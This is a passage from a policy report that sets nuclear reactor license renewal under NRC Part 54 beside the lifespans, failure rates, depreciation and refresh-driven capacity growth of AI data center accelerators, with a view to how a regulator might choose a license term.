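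The owner also has to check the prediction against real steel. Most vessels contain small samples of their own metal, closer to the fuel than the wall. These samples collect neutrons faster, so breaking one in a laboratory indicates roughly how the wall will behave years later. If the weld still exceeded the limit, the owner would have to justify continued operation with a more detailed analysis or heat-treat the vessel to restore the steel.

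### Why the existing requirements carry forward

Renewal does not reopen a reactor's current licensing basis, which is the set of requirements and commitments in force for that plant. These include NRC regulations, license conditions, the plant's design basis and the owner's written promises. The owner does not have to compile these into one document for renewal, or prove again that the plant complies with them.

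The NRC limits renewal to aging and possibly a few other issues that matter only in the added years. It reasons that it has a duty to keep plants safe every day, so if a flood wall is too low, it should order a higher one now, without waiting for the license to expire. A plant that is safe enough on the last day of its old license should also be safe enough the next morning, except for problems that come with age. The NRC also requires the plant to meet its licensing basis "in the same manner and to the same extent" as before.

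If a reviewer finds a problem with current operations, Section 54.30 requires the owner to resolve it under the existing license. The NRC does not have to settle it before renewing the license.

The licensing basis that carries forward includes any requirements the NRC added during the license term. While the NRC reviews a renewal application, the owner must update the application each year to reflect any change in the licensing basis that affects it.

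### How the 1995 amendment narrowed the review

The NRC first adopted Part 54 in December 1991 and rewrote it before renewing any licenses. The original version focused on "age-related degradation unique to license renewal", and neither the agency nor the utilities could work out what that meant. Pipes start corroding when the plant opens, and the NRC knew of no type of aging that begins only after year 40. The rule also left unclear how much credit owners should get for maintenance programs that already dealt with aging.

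Under the 1995 amendment, owners no longer had to identify every mechanism of aging, such as the chemical process attacking a pipe, as long as they could manage its effects. The NRC excluded all active parts and all parts on replacement schedules from the review.

It also removed a category of equipment from the scope. The 1991 rule had covered everything with an operating requirement in the plant's technical specifications, which are the binding limits on how the plant runs. That included weather and earthquake instruments, which the NRC thought had little or no direct bearing on public health and safety.

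Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the change "has not been precipitated by any realization about reactor aging and safety". The NRC answered that it now understood aging as a continuous process with no technical link to the license term, and that existing programs would manage much of it.

Both accounts are partly right. The NRC's history of the amendment begins with a utility's complaint, which a law firm submitted for Northern States Power in November 1992. The agency said it wanted a "more stable and predictable" process, but the old test was also unworkable. If, as the NRC argues, nothing special happens to the equipment at year 40, there is no technical reason to hold the main review of passive parts around that time. The timing depends on a date that Congress chose for other reasons.

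### Equipment that turns up after the review

After a license is renewed, section 54.37(b) requires the owner to add "newly identified" equipment to the safety analysis report and describe how the plant will manage that equipment's aging. The NRC applies this to equipment that was already in the plant but left out of the review, and to equipment that comes into scope because the licensing basis has changed.

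The NRC has not applied the requirement to newly installed equipment because it assumed this equipment would not reach forty years of service before the license ended. A pipe installed in year 25, for example, is 35 years old when a sixty-year license expires. With longer renewals, such equipment could reach forty years, so the July 2026 proposal would extend the requirement to equipment installed between the review and the start of the renewed term.

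The same proposal would reduce paperwork. Owners would update the safety analysis report only when the new equipment affected its summary of aging programs or time-limited analyses, but they would have to keep the full evaluation for NRC inspectors. Outsiders who rely on published documents could therefore lose more information than inspectors, who would still have the full evaluation.

### The proposal to use risk estimates

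Part 54 treats all passive, long-lived parts in its scope the same way, however serious the consequences of their failure would be. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let owners use risk estimates to decide which parts need an aging-management review and how to manage them. Owners could still choose the current method.

The estimates would come from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, then work out which combinations of further failures would damage the core and how likely each combination is. The NRC considered allowing such estimates in 1995 and decided the data and models weren't good enough. It now says standards have matured and plants already use risk assessments for other purposes, such as deciding how often to test equipment.

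The new method could let engineers spend less time on parts that hardly matter. But these models often give passive parts a low share of the risk because those parts have rarely failed, so applying the method mechanically could remove many of the parts the review exists to examine. The proposal bars dropping parts just because they have been reliable, which should prevent the crudest cases.

Aging can also damage several parts at once. Suppose a plant has two backup pipes, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If the same corrosion is thinning both at the same rate, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. The NRC mentions this common-cause aging as a reason for caution. A useful test of the final rule will be whether it requires owners to model common-cause aging or only to discuss it.

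### The argument over what renewal excludes

Critics of Part 54 say that renewal excludes what a plant's neighbors most want the government to re-examine. Before the NRC extends a license by twenty years, neighbors may reasonably ask whether the area could still be evacuated, whether too many people now live nearby, and whether the NRC would approve the plant there today. Under 10 CFR 50.47, the NRC can renew a license without making a new finding on emergency plans.

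Andrew Spano, the elected executive of Westchester County, New York, where Indian Point stood, tried to change this in 2005. He petitioned the NRC to hold renewals to the same standards as applications for new plants, including those on population and evacuation. The NRC refused in 2006, saying it already dealt with these issues through continuous oversight.

Climate change raises a similar dispute. According to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ignores climate danger* (nuclear-news, 2026), an article from Beyond Nuclear, congressional auditors concluded in April 2024 that the NRC did not fully consider worsening heat, storms and floods when licensing reactors and renewing licenses. They criticized the agency for relying on historical weather data.

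The NRC's reply is strongest for urgent dangers. After Fukushima, for example, it told every American plant to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards using current methods. But the agency acted only after a disaster abroad, and slow changes, such as a suburb growing near a plant, may never produce an event that forces the agency to act.

Outsiders are also in a weaker position between renewals. A petitioner with a valid objection to a renewal can get a hearing. Between renewals, anyone can ask the NRC under 10 CFR 2.206 to take action against a plant, but the staff decide whether to act, and courts generally won't review a refusal.

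Continuous oversight has failed badly at least once. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The agency instead let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant.

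Davis-Besse was then nearly 25 years into its first license. The case weakens the NRC's claim that its daily oversight is adequate, but it gives little support to the critics' remedy, because a broader review at year 40 would have come far too late.

### The 2026 ruling on severe accidents

Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club lost a related case in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, in July 2026. The case concerned the 2024 generic environmental statement, which covers 80 issues and settles 59 of them for every plant. One of the 59 is the effect of severe accidents, which damage the reactor core. The NRC rated this effect "small" because such accidents could be terrible but are very unlikely.

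The groups argued that the estimate should have accounted for climate change and for equipment failing more often as it ages. The NRC had assumed a constant failure rate, reasoning that Part 54 and the Maintenance Rule would control aging. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025) reports that at the October 2025 hearing, Judge Patricia Millett asked how an assessment could be reasonable if it looked at past risk instead of future risk.

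Millett nevertheless joined the unanimous decision for the NRC. Judge Garcia wrote in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) that the agency could rely partly on its aging rules because it had also studied the accidents. In 2012 the same court rejected an NRC analysis of leaks from spent-fuel pools, partly because the agency had cited its monitoring program without properly studying future leaks.

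The size of the safety margin also mattered. Recent estimates of severe-accident impacts were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious upper limits the NRC had used in 1996 and already considered small. Other factors the NRC examined would raise the risk four- or fivefold, but even a fivefold increase would leave the impacts about 24 times below those limits. The groups offered no estimate showing that aging or worse storms could raise the risk enough to close that gap.

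However, the margin is an average, and a plant with an unusual site or design could have much less. The court also did not decide that the NRC's estimate was correct. Judges give agencies wide latitude on technical questions in environmental reviews, so the NRC only had to give a reasonable explanation. In a press release reproduced in TMIA's *US DC Circ Court denies Beyond Nuclear Petition for Review of NRC* (2026), Beyond Nuclear said the decision "does not serve public safety." The groups promised to keep fighting long license extensions.

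In the case, the NRC defended a constant failure rate by pointing to the aging programs. Under its proposal to use risk estimates, an owner could use a risk model that assumes a constant failure rate to drop a part from those programs. The NRC's defense of the assumption would then no longer apply to that part, so the NRC would need to require a separate check of how the part might age without the program.

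Garcia stressed that people could still raise problems specific to one plant. A participant in a renewal case can show special circumstances and ask the NRC to waive a generic finding. The owner must disclose significant new information about environmental effects. The NRC also plans to revisit the generic statement every ten years.

Some of these routes may soon close. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to exempt reactor renewals from environmental review (Frazin, 2026, *Federal government proposes to lessen nuclear reactor environmental reviews*). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, warned that without these reviews the public might not understand "how bad things could get". A second proposed NRC rule, open for comment until December 17, would end mandatory reviews of renewals by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts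 (Gayed, 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*). If both changes take effect, the staff's aging review will be the main check left in a renewal, and an outsider worried about floods or evacuation will depend almost entirely on the NRC's willingness to act between renewals.

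## How long does AI hardware stay in service?

A reactor's renewal review concentrates on parts the owner never replaces. The most important parts of a data center are its accelerators, which the operator does replace. People commonly estimate that accelerators last three to five years. That estimate is about right for how long a chip design is used to train frontier models, but it is too low for how long most chips keep working. Rental prices in 2026 suggest it is also too low for how long they make money. The large cloud companies spread the cost of most servers over five or six years in their accounts.

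A regulator choosing a license term needs to be clear about whether it means the time a chip spends training frontier models or its total time in service. A chip that no longer trains frontier models may stay in the same rack for several more years, running trained models for customers.

### How often accelerators fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 H100s. 3DTested, a hardware site, reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops. Of the 419 unexpected ones, faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in the chips' high-speed memory caused another 72. Over a full year, that would be about nine stoppages for every 100 chips:

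(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

Meta was counting interruptions to the job, not dead chips. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one stops all the others until the job restarts from a saved copy. Only three of the stoppages needed significant manual work. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that most memory errors clear once the chip swaps the bad row of memory for a spare and restarts. People often quote Meta's count as a 9% annual failure rate, which would wrongly imply that about 43% of the chips are gone after six years.

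Counts of replaced chips are better evidence. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Over 895 days, staff replaced four of Delta's 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) because they would no longer start. Over 146 days, staff replaced two of its 608 H100s because of memory errors the chips could not repair.

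| Machine | Chips | Period | Event | Number | Per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 cluster | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Job stopped by a GPU or memory fault | 220 | 9.1 |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | Chip replaced | 4 | 0.36 |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | Chip replaced | 2 | 0.82 |

Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. For the H100s, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Even at 3%, about five out of six chips would still be working after six years.

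Delta's chips were also used less heavily than those in a frontier training cluster. Average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The A100 count begins after a testing period in which staff replaced faulty hardware. Across the whole machine, the average time between serious errors rose from about 9 minutes during testing to 84 minutes in normal operation. This fits the start of what engineers call a bathtub curve, in which failures are common at first, then rare for a long stretch, then more common as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues found no clear upward trend in errors, but two and a half years may be too short to see one.

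Newer chips aren't more durable in every way. On Delta, an H100 had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as an A100, probably because it has more than twice as much memory. The H100's other components were much more reliable than the A100's.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, has longer records. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues examined double-bit errors on the lab's Summit supercomputer, which had more than 27,000 V100s, the generation before the A100. A double-bit error is a memory error that the chip can detect but not correct, and it always ends the running job. According to Zeoli, only 0.4% of Summit's chips had one in five and a half years, at more than 80% utilization.

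That is reassuring about memory, but it doesn't show how often chips are replaced, because a chip can survive a double-bit error and can fail in other ways. On Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge machine, operators also replaced GPUs that had lost their connection to the rest of the computer, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both a GPU's position in its cabinet and the cabinet's position in the room affected how soon the GPU failed.

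Titan also shows why it is risky to assume that a low failure rate will last. A failing resistor forced Oak Ridge to swap GPUs around 2017, and notes on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* treat the chips from before and after the swap as separate batches. One shared weakness can disable many parts at about the same time, as corrosion can in a reactor's backup pipes.

A much shorter estimate, one to three years, has a weak source. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an Alphabet architect whose name it could not verify, quoted by an investor on social media. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* still repeated the claim in August 2026. According to Zeoli, Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that the company was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own accelerators, at full utilization.

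Cloud companies have kept older Nvidia chips in service for about as long. By Zeoli's count, Microsoft's Azure withdrew the V100 in September 2025 at eight years old, and Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026 at nine. Both companies dropped the K80 at about seven. These dates are when the last customers had to leave, so many chips of each type may have been retired earlier. Zeoli says none of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. Software support can end before the chips fail. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the new version of CUDA, the software that most programs use to run on its chips.

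### How long a chip design trains frontier models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured the "frontier lifespan" of commercial accelerators. This is the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have been trained on it. A model counted as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Some designs may still be used for new frontier models, so Epoch excluded any chip with a frontier model published in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip had been no longer than that.

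Five designs from the V100 onward remained, with a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Before the V100, developers spread frontier training over a wider variety of chips, and each design trained about two frontier models on average, compared with about nine for the newer designs.

Five designs is a small sample, and the median may be too low because it excludes chips still in use, which are most likely to be the longest-lasting designs. But Epoch counts from a chip's release, and few sites install one that soon. If an operator installs a chip a year after release, and the last model comes out three months after its training ends, the site gets about two years and eight months of frontier training out of the 3.9 years.

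When Epoch widened the analysis from frontier models to all notable ones, the median lifespan fell to 2.1 years because the wider group includes less popular chips that developers soon stopped using. It fell even though smaller models should be able to use older chips. The lifespans of individual designs ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 years, so at least one remained useful for training well after the usual frontier lifespan.

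A regulator cannot tell from any of this when the chips will leave the building. After frontier training, an operator can use them for smaller training jobs or for inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

### When an old chip stops paying its way

Once an operator has bought a chip, running it makes sense as long as it earns more than it costs in power, space and upkeep, unless something more profitable could use the same space and power. Rental prices are the best public evidence of what a chip earns.

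The price of renting an H100 fell steeply and then rose. Zeoli reports that renting one cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 they had risen to $2.35, and on September 14 the spot price, for short-term rentals, was $2.75.

The A100 is older, so it better shows how the economics change with age. Amazon offered it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli puts the cost of running one at about 40 cents an hour, mostly for data center space. If the rent kept falling by 18% a year, as it has on average since 2020, it would reach 40 cents in about six more years, when the design would be twelve years old.

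At least one customer has agreed to rent A100 chips into 2029, under a contract that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the continuing profits to power shortages and older infrastructure. New chips are hard to install where there is no spare power, and an older hall may not be able to house them.

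A power shortage can also be a reason to remove old chips. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, made this argument in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. If a site can't get more electricity, each old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to do more work. An operator might therefore scrap a chip that still covers its running costs.

The return on new chips depends on their price and how much more they earn per kilowatt than the old ones. An H100 draws about 700 watts and an A100 about 400, so a kilowatt can run about 1.4 H100s or 2.5 A100s. At rental prices of $2.75 an hour for an H100 and $1.30 for an A100, it would earn $3.93 an hour from H100s or $3.25 from A100s. If the chips are rented out 70% of the time, replacing A100s with H100s would earn the operator about $2,900 more a year for each H100. Zeoli estimates that an H100 cost $40,000 in 2023,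 including its share of the server, network and storage. At that price, the replacement would take well over a decade to pay for itself. More efficient chips would make a stronger case for replacement.

Nvidia says that older chips have a healthy second-hand market and that owners can redeploy them for inference, scientific computing and other work. Kshirsagar replied that there are too few buyers for the number of chips Nvidia now sells, and that each new generation lowers the price of the last. He cited December 2025 rents of $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, which he thought barely covered running costs. He expected H100s to become uneconomical at sites short of power once Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, was widely available.

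Contrary to that forecast, H100 rents rose in 2026. If Zeoli's estimate of running costs is right, even the December prices were well above those costs. But this is only one year of strong demand, and a glut of new chips could push rents down again. Operators would then decide whether to keep old hardware based on the lower rents.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may support demand for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn argues that this demand keeps older Nvidia chips useful, but the company sells data on computing prices and so has an interest in an active rental market.

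Kshirsagar's doubts about resale look better founded. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, a financial newsletter, argues that operators rarely dismantle or move a rack once it is installed. It also found that credit agreements at CoreWeave and two similar companies bar routine sales of GPU servers. Linda Li of Re-Teck, an equipment recovery company, argues that operators should plan the hardware's next use before installing it (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). If resale is difficult, operators have more reason to keep old chips working where they are.

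### How long companies expect servers to last

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine. This is called depreciation, and the period is the asset's useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight. A longer useful life makes profits look higher in the early years, although the company has spent the same cash.

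The large technology companies used to write off servers over three or four years. SiliconANGLE describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all moved to six years by 2023, before most of the spending on AI hardware began. Two of the companies below have since changed their estimates of how long servers last.

| Company | Equipment | Useful life | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Some servers and network equipment | 5 years | Cut from 6 in early 2025 |
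| Meta | Most servers and network equipment | 5.5 years | Lengthened in early 2025 |
| Microsoft | Servers and network equipment | 2 to 6 years | Lengthened in July 2022 |

Cooper (2026) reports in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that Amazon attributed its cut to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Amazon also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Microsoft's range comes from a company filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

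Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks these lives are far too long. In November 2025 he argued that companies buying Nvidia hardware on a two-to-three-year product cycle should not be lengthening the useful life they assign to it. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

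Burry is right that managers choose the estimates of useful life and that longer estimates raise reported profits. But owners don't necessarily discard old hardware when a new product comes out every two or three years. Nvidia has released several generations since the A100, and customers are still signing contracts for A100s. The company's chief financial officer says they remain fully utilized, according to Zeoli. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued at a conference in November 2026 that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

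Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, isn't persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. Useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can reasonably give different figures for the same server. A shorter life also doesn't always mean a larger annual charge. If one company keeps a $40,000 chip for six years until it is worthless, and another sells the same chip for $20,000 after three, both should charge about $6,667 a year. A company whose estimate is too long will eventually have to report a loss or raise its depreciation.

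Rajgopal accepts neither side's argument as proof. An old chip can be fully booked and still earn much less than its owner expected, so continued use doesn't show that the accounts are right. Quick replacement doesn't prove that the old chips had lost their value, either. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough about their chips for outsiders to check.

Zeoli's main complaint is about the timing of depreciation. An H100 bought in late 2023 would have earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. If rents stayed at $2.35 an hour from the fourth year on, it would earn about $101,000 in six years, half of it in the first two. Companies usually charge the same depreciation every year, so profits look high when the chips are new and fall later. This can happen even if six years is the correct useful life.

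The six-year estimate is also largely untested on the chips bought during the AI boom. If an operator's fleet grows by 50% a year and each chip lasts six years, 61% of the chips are no more than two years old at any time. H100s installed in 2023 won't turn six until 2029. Amazon's early retirements are better evidence of what operators do than any company's forecast, but they don't show how long its AI chips in particular will last.

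For licensing, the useful lives in company accounts are best treated as managers' expectations of how long hardware will stay in service. They are public and audited, but a company can change them without changing any of its hardware.

### Buildings, power and cooling

A data center building lasts much longer than its servers. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said it was extending the estimated life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25, based on its operating history and how it expects to use them. A building that lasts 25 years could house four or five successive sets of servers.

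This estimate also affects which leases Microsoft counts as capital spending. The company includes finance leases in its reported total, and under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life is generally a finance lease. Companies often set the cutoff at 75%. A 15-year lease would cover all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Microsoft told investors that more of its future data center leases would therefore fall outside its capital spending. It expects little effect on operating income in the first year.

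In the quarter it was reporting, Microsoft still put about two-thirds of its $41 billion in capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs.

Companies seldom publish separate useful-life figures for power and cooling equipment. As a rough guide, a large transformer can last 30 years or more, and a diesel generator or a chiller about 20. The uninterruptible power supplies that carry the load until the generators start may last 10 to 15 years, but their lead-acid batteries often need replacing after about five. Cooper notes that US accounting rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate each major component separately. A single figure for a data center can therefore cover equipment with very different lives.

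Power and cooling systems can also become unsuitable before they wear out. Rajgopal points out that new chips are not drop-in replacements and may need new buildings, power and cooling. An air-cooled hall may need new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers before it can take liquid-cooled racks. The owner might rebuild the hall when replacing the old chips, or keep the old chips longer to put off the expense.

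### Why a site rarely has one refresh date

Operators usually install accelerators in large batches. The chips in one training job have to keep pace with each other, so it helps if they are identical, and each generation needs its own racks, network and cooling. Deliveries, construction and customer contracts also tend to come in blocks. Companies publish little about when they replace hardware at particular sites, but the available evidence suggests they replace it in batches too.

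Delta is a small example of a system with hardware of two ages. Its A100s have been in regular operation since October 2022, and its H100s since October 2024. The university runs them as two separate systems with shared storage, and the newer chips did not replace the older ones.

A commercial site can have many more. Suppose an operator fills one hall a year from 2025 to 2028 and replaces the chips in each hall after five years. The replacements would run from 2030 to 2033. Under a five-year license starting in January 2027, the operator would fill two more halls and replace the chips in two others before the license expired. A customer's contract could delay one of those replacements, and a power shortage could bring another forward.

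Between refreshes, technicians replace chips that fail. At the rate recorded for Delta's H100s, technicians at a site with 100,000 of them would replace about 820 a year, or more than two a day. Using the same model leaves the site's peak capacity unchanged, but refitting a hall with a newer generation can multiply it.

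## How does a refresh change what a site can do and the risk it poses?

A reactor gains little capacity after it opens. Its license sets the maximum heat the core may produce, and an owner who wants to raise that limit must ask the NRC to amend the license. The largest increases the NRC has approved are about 20%. Parts that the owner never replaces, including the vessel, slowly deteriorate. By contrast, replacing old accelerators with newer ones increases the arithmetic a data center can do with a fixed power supply.

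A simple formula gives the size of the gain:

peak capacity = (site power ÷ power per accelerator) × FLOP/s per accelerator

The part in parentheses is the number of chips the site can run. Power per accelerator has to include the chip's share of the power used by other equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and cooling.

### A 100-megawatt site, refilled twice

If overhead doubles an H100's 700 watts to 1.4 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site can run about 71,000 of the chips:

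100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

71,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic

The assumed overhead could be too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centers. At that share, each H100 would need 1.75 kilowatts, so the site would hold 57,000 chips and perform a total of 5.7 × 10^19 operations per second.

Now suppose the operator refills the site with Blackwell Ultra, a later Nvidia generation sold in racks of 72 chips called the GB300 NVL72. Each chip draws 1,400 watts, according to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If overhead doubles that figure, the site can power about 36,000 chips.

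Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 chips of the next generation, Rubin, at 2.5 kilowatts each. Nvidia assumes the operator follows its data center design, so other sites might fit fewer.

| Accelerator | Chips in 100 MW | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | 4-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 71,000 | 0.7 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^20 | No 4-bit mode |
| Blackwell Ultra | 36,000 | 0.9 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^20 |
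| Rubin | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^20 | 14 × 10^20 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the site first passes 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order, when the operator installs Rubin chips. This result doesn't depend much on overhead, because the site would stay below the threshold only if each Rubin chip used more than 4 kilowatts. The Blackwell Ultra result is more sensitive to overhead, because the site would reach the threshold if each chip used 2.5 kilowatts instead of 2.8.

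In 8-bit arithmetic, the site was over the threshold on the day it opened with H100s, before any refresh took place.

The measured size of a refresh also depends on the precision at which operations are counted. Moving from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin multiplies each chip's 16-bit speed by about 1.6 and its 8-bit speed by about 3.5. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to Nvidia's emphasis on low-precision arithmetic. A rule that counted only 16-bit operations would miss most of the improvement, even though developers can already do some of their training at lower precision.

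Nvidia's 16-bit performance figures for Blackwell Ultra and Rubin aren't directly comparable. Nvidia lists a GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) rack at 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but according to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Most training doesn't use this shortcut, so the table uses half the listed figure. Nvidia's figure for Rubin already leaves sparsity out. An operator who copied both numbers would report 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra and 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s for Rubin, which would wrongly suggest that the newer chips had made the site slower.

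The extra capacity shortens training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the site would need about 200 days to do that much computation on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. With Rubin chips it would need about 90 days in 16-bit, or three weeks in 8-bit. An inspector might find the building and grid connection unchanged after the refresh, and fewer chips than before.

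If the operator sells its old H100s instead of scrapping them, another site could gain up to 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

### What compounding does over a license term

If performance per watt improved by 30% a year, a site that always had the latest chips would have 3.7 times its original capacity after five years and about 190 times after twenty:

1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 and 1.3^20 ≈ 190

The best current estimate is higher, at roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had historically doubled every two years, and Epoch AI still gave about the same rate in 2026. At 40% a year, capacity would grow 5.4 times in five years and about 840 times in twenty.

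The 100-megawatt example provides a rough check. H100s began shipping in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. Over those four years, the site's capacity rose about 2.3 times in 16-bit arithmetic, or 23% a year, and about five times in 8-bit, or 49% a year.

| Yearly gain per watt | Basis | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 2.8× | 7.9× | 63× |
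| 30% | Illustration | 3.7× | 14× | 190× |
| 40% | Epoch AI's trend | 5.4× | 29× | 840× |
| 49% | H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | 7.3× | 54× | 2,900× |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, especially the twenty-year ones, which extrapolate far beyond a short record. Small differences in the yearly rate compound into a 46-fold spread after twenty years.

There are also reasons to expect efficiency gains to slow somewhat. Epoch measured its trend in 16-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's recent chips have fallen behind it. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, counting only the chip's own power. Blackwell Ultra, three years later, performs about 1.8 × 10^12, only about a quarter more. Much of the recent progress has come from using shorter numbers, and designers can't repeat that for long, because two more halvings would take 4-bit numbers down to a single bit.

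A real site would also gain capacity in jumps. An operator who replaced all the chips in years 5, 10 and 15 would finish a twenty-year license on chips from year 15. At 40% growth a year, the site would then have about 156 times its original capacity. That is far less than 840 times, but the site would still be very different from the one the regulator first examined.

A site's power supply can grow too. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That measures the largest site at each date, so it doesn't show how fast a typical site expands. But any increase in power multiplies the gain from more efficient chips. An operator who doubled a site's power while installing chips that did 5.4 times as much computation per watt would have almost eleven times the computing capacity.

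A site can also gain capacity while its share of the world's AI computing power shrinks. The world total grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, so a fixed-power site that increased its capacity by 40% over that year would have lost nearly half its share. If the government mainly worries about who can build the most advanced model, such a site becomes less important over time, even with regular refreshes. If it worries about a particular ability, such as training a model that can break into power stations, the growth in the site's absolute capacity matters more.

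### Running agents

Peak computing power is a poor guide to how many AI agents a site can run. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program.) In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

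Both figures cover chips worldwide, and much of the growth came from installing more chips. Dividing one figure by the other removes that effect. The capacity to run agents rose by about 77% per unit of 8-bit computing power.

Memory explains much of the difference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights and their record of the task so far, so they can spend much of their time waiting for data. Rubin can read its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, 2.4 times Blackwell Ultra's 8, while its 16-bit arithmetic is 1.6 times as fast. Faster links between chips also help, because a large model must be split across many of them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore combines memory, communication between chips and FLOP/s in a single index.

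Manufacturers' claims about running models are harder to use. Nvidia advertises a 50-fold increase in "AI factory output" for the GB300 over its H100 generation. It multiplies a tenfold gain in how fast each user receives an answer by a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt. Only the fivefold gain measures how much more a site produces from the same power. Nvidia also compares the new chips running in 4-bit arithmetic with the old ones running in 8-bit, and labels the results as projections.

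For a regulator, running more agents is a different kind of change from training a model faster. Without training anything new, a site that can run five times as many copies of a model can search five times as many programs for security flaws at once, or carry out five times as many research experiments.

### Better software on the same chips

An operator can also increase what a site can do without changing the hardware. Engineers write programs that waste less of a chip's time, and developers get the same ability from smaller models. Epoch AI expects these improvements to let cheaper future models quickly match today's best.

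Prices are the most accessible evidence of software progress, and by some measures they have fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that reflects cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins. But chips' performance per watt improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so hardware is unlikely to explain most of even a 9-fold drop.

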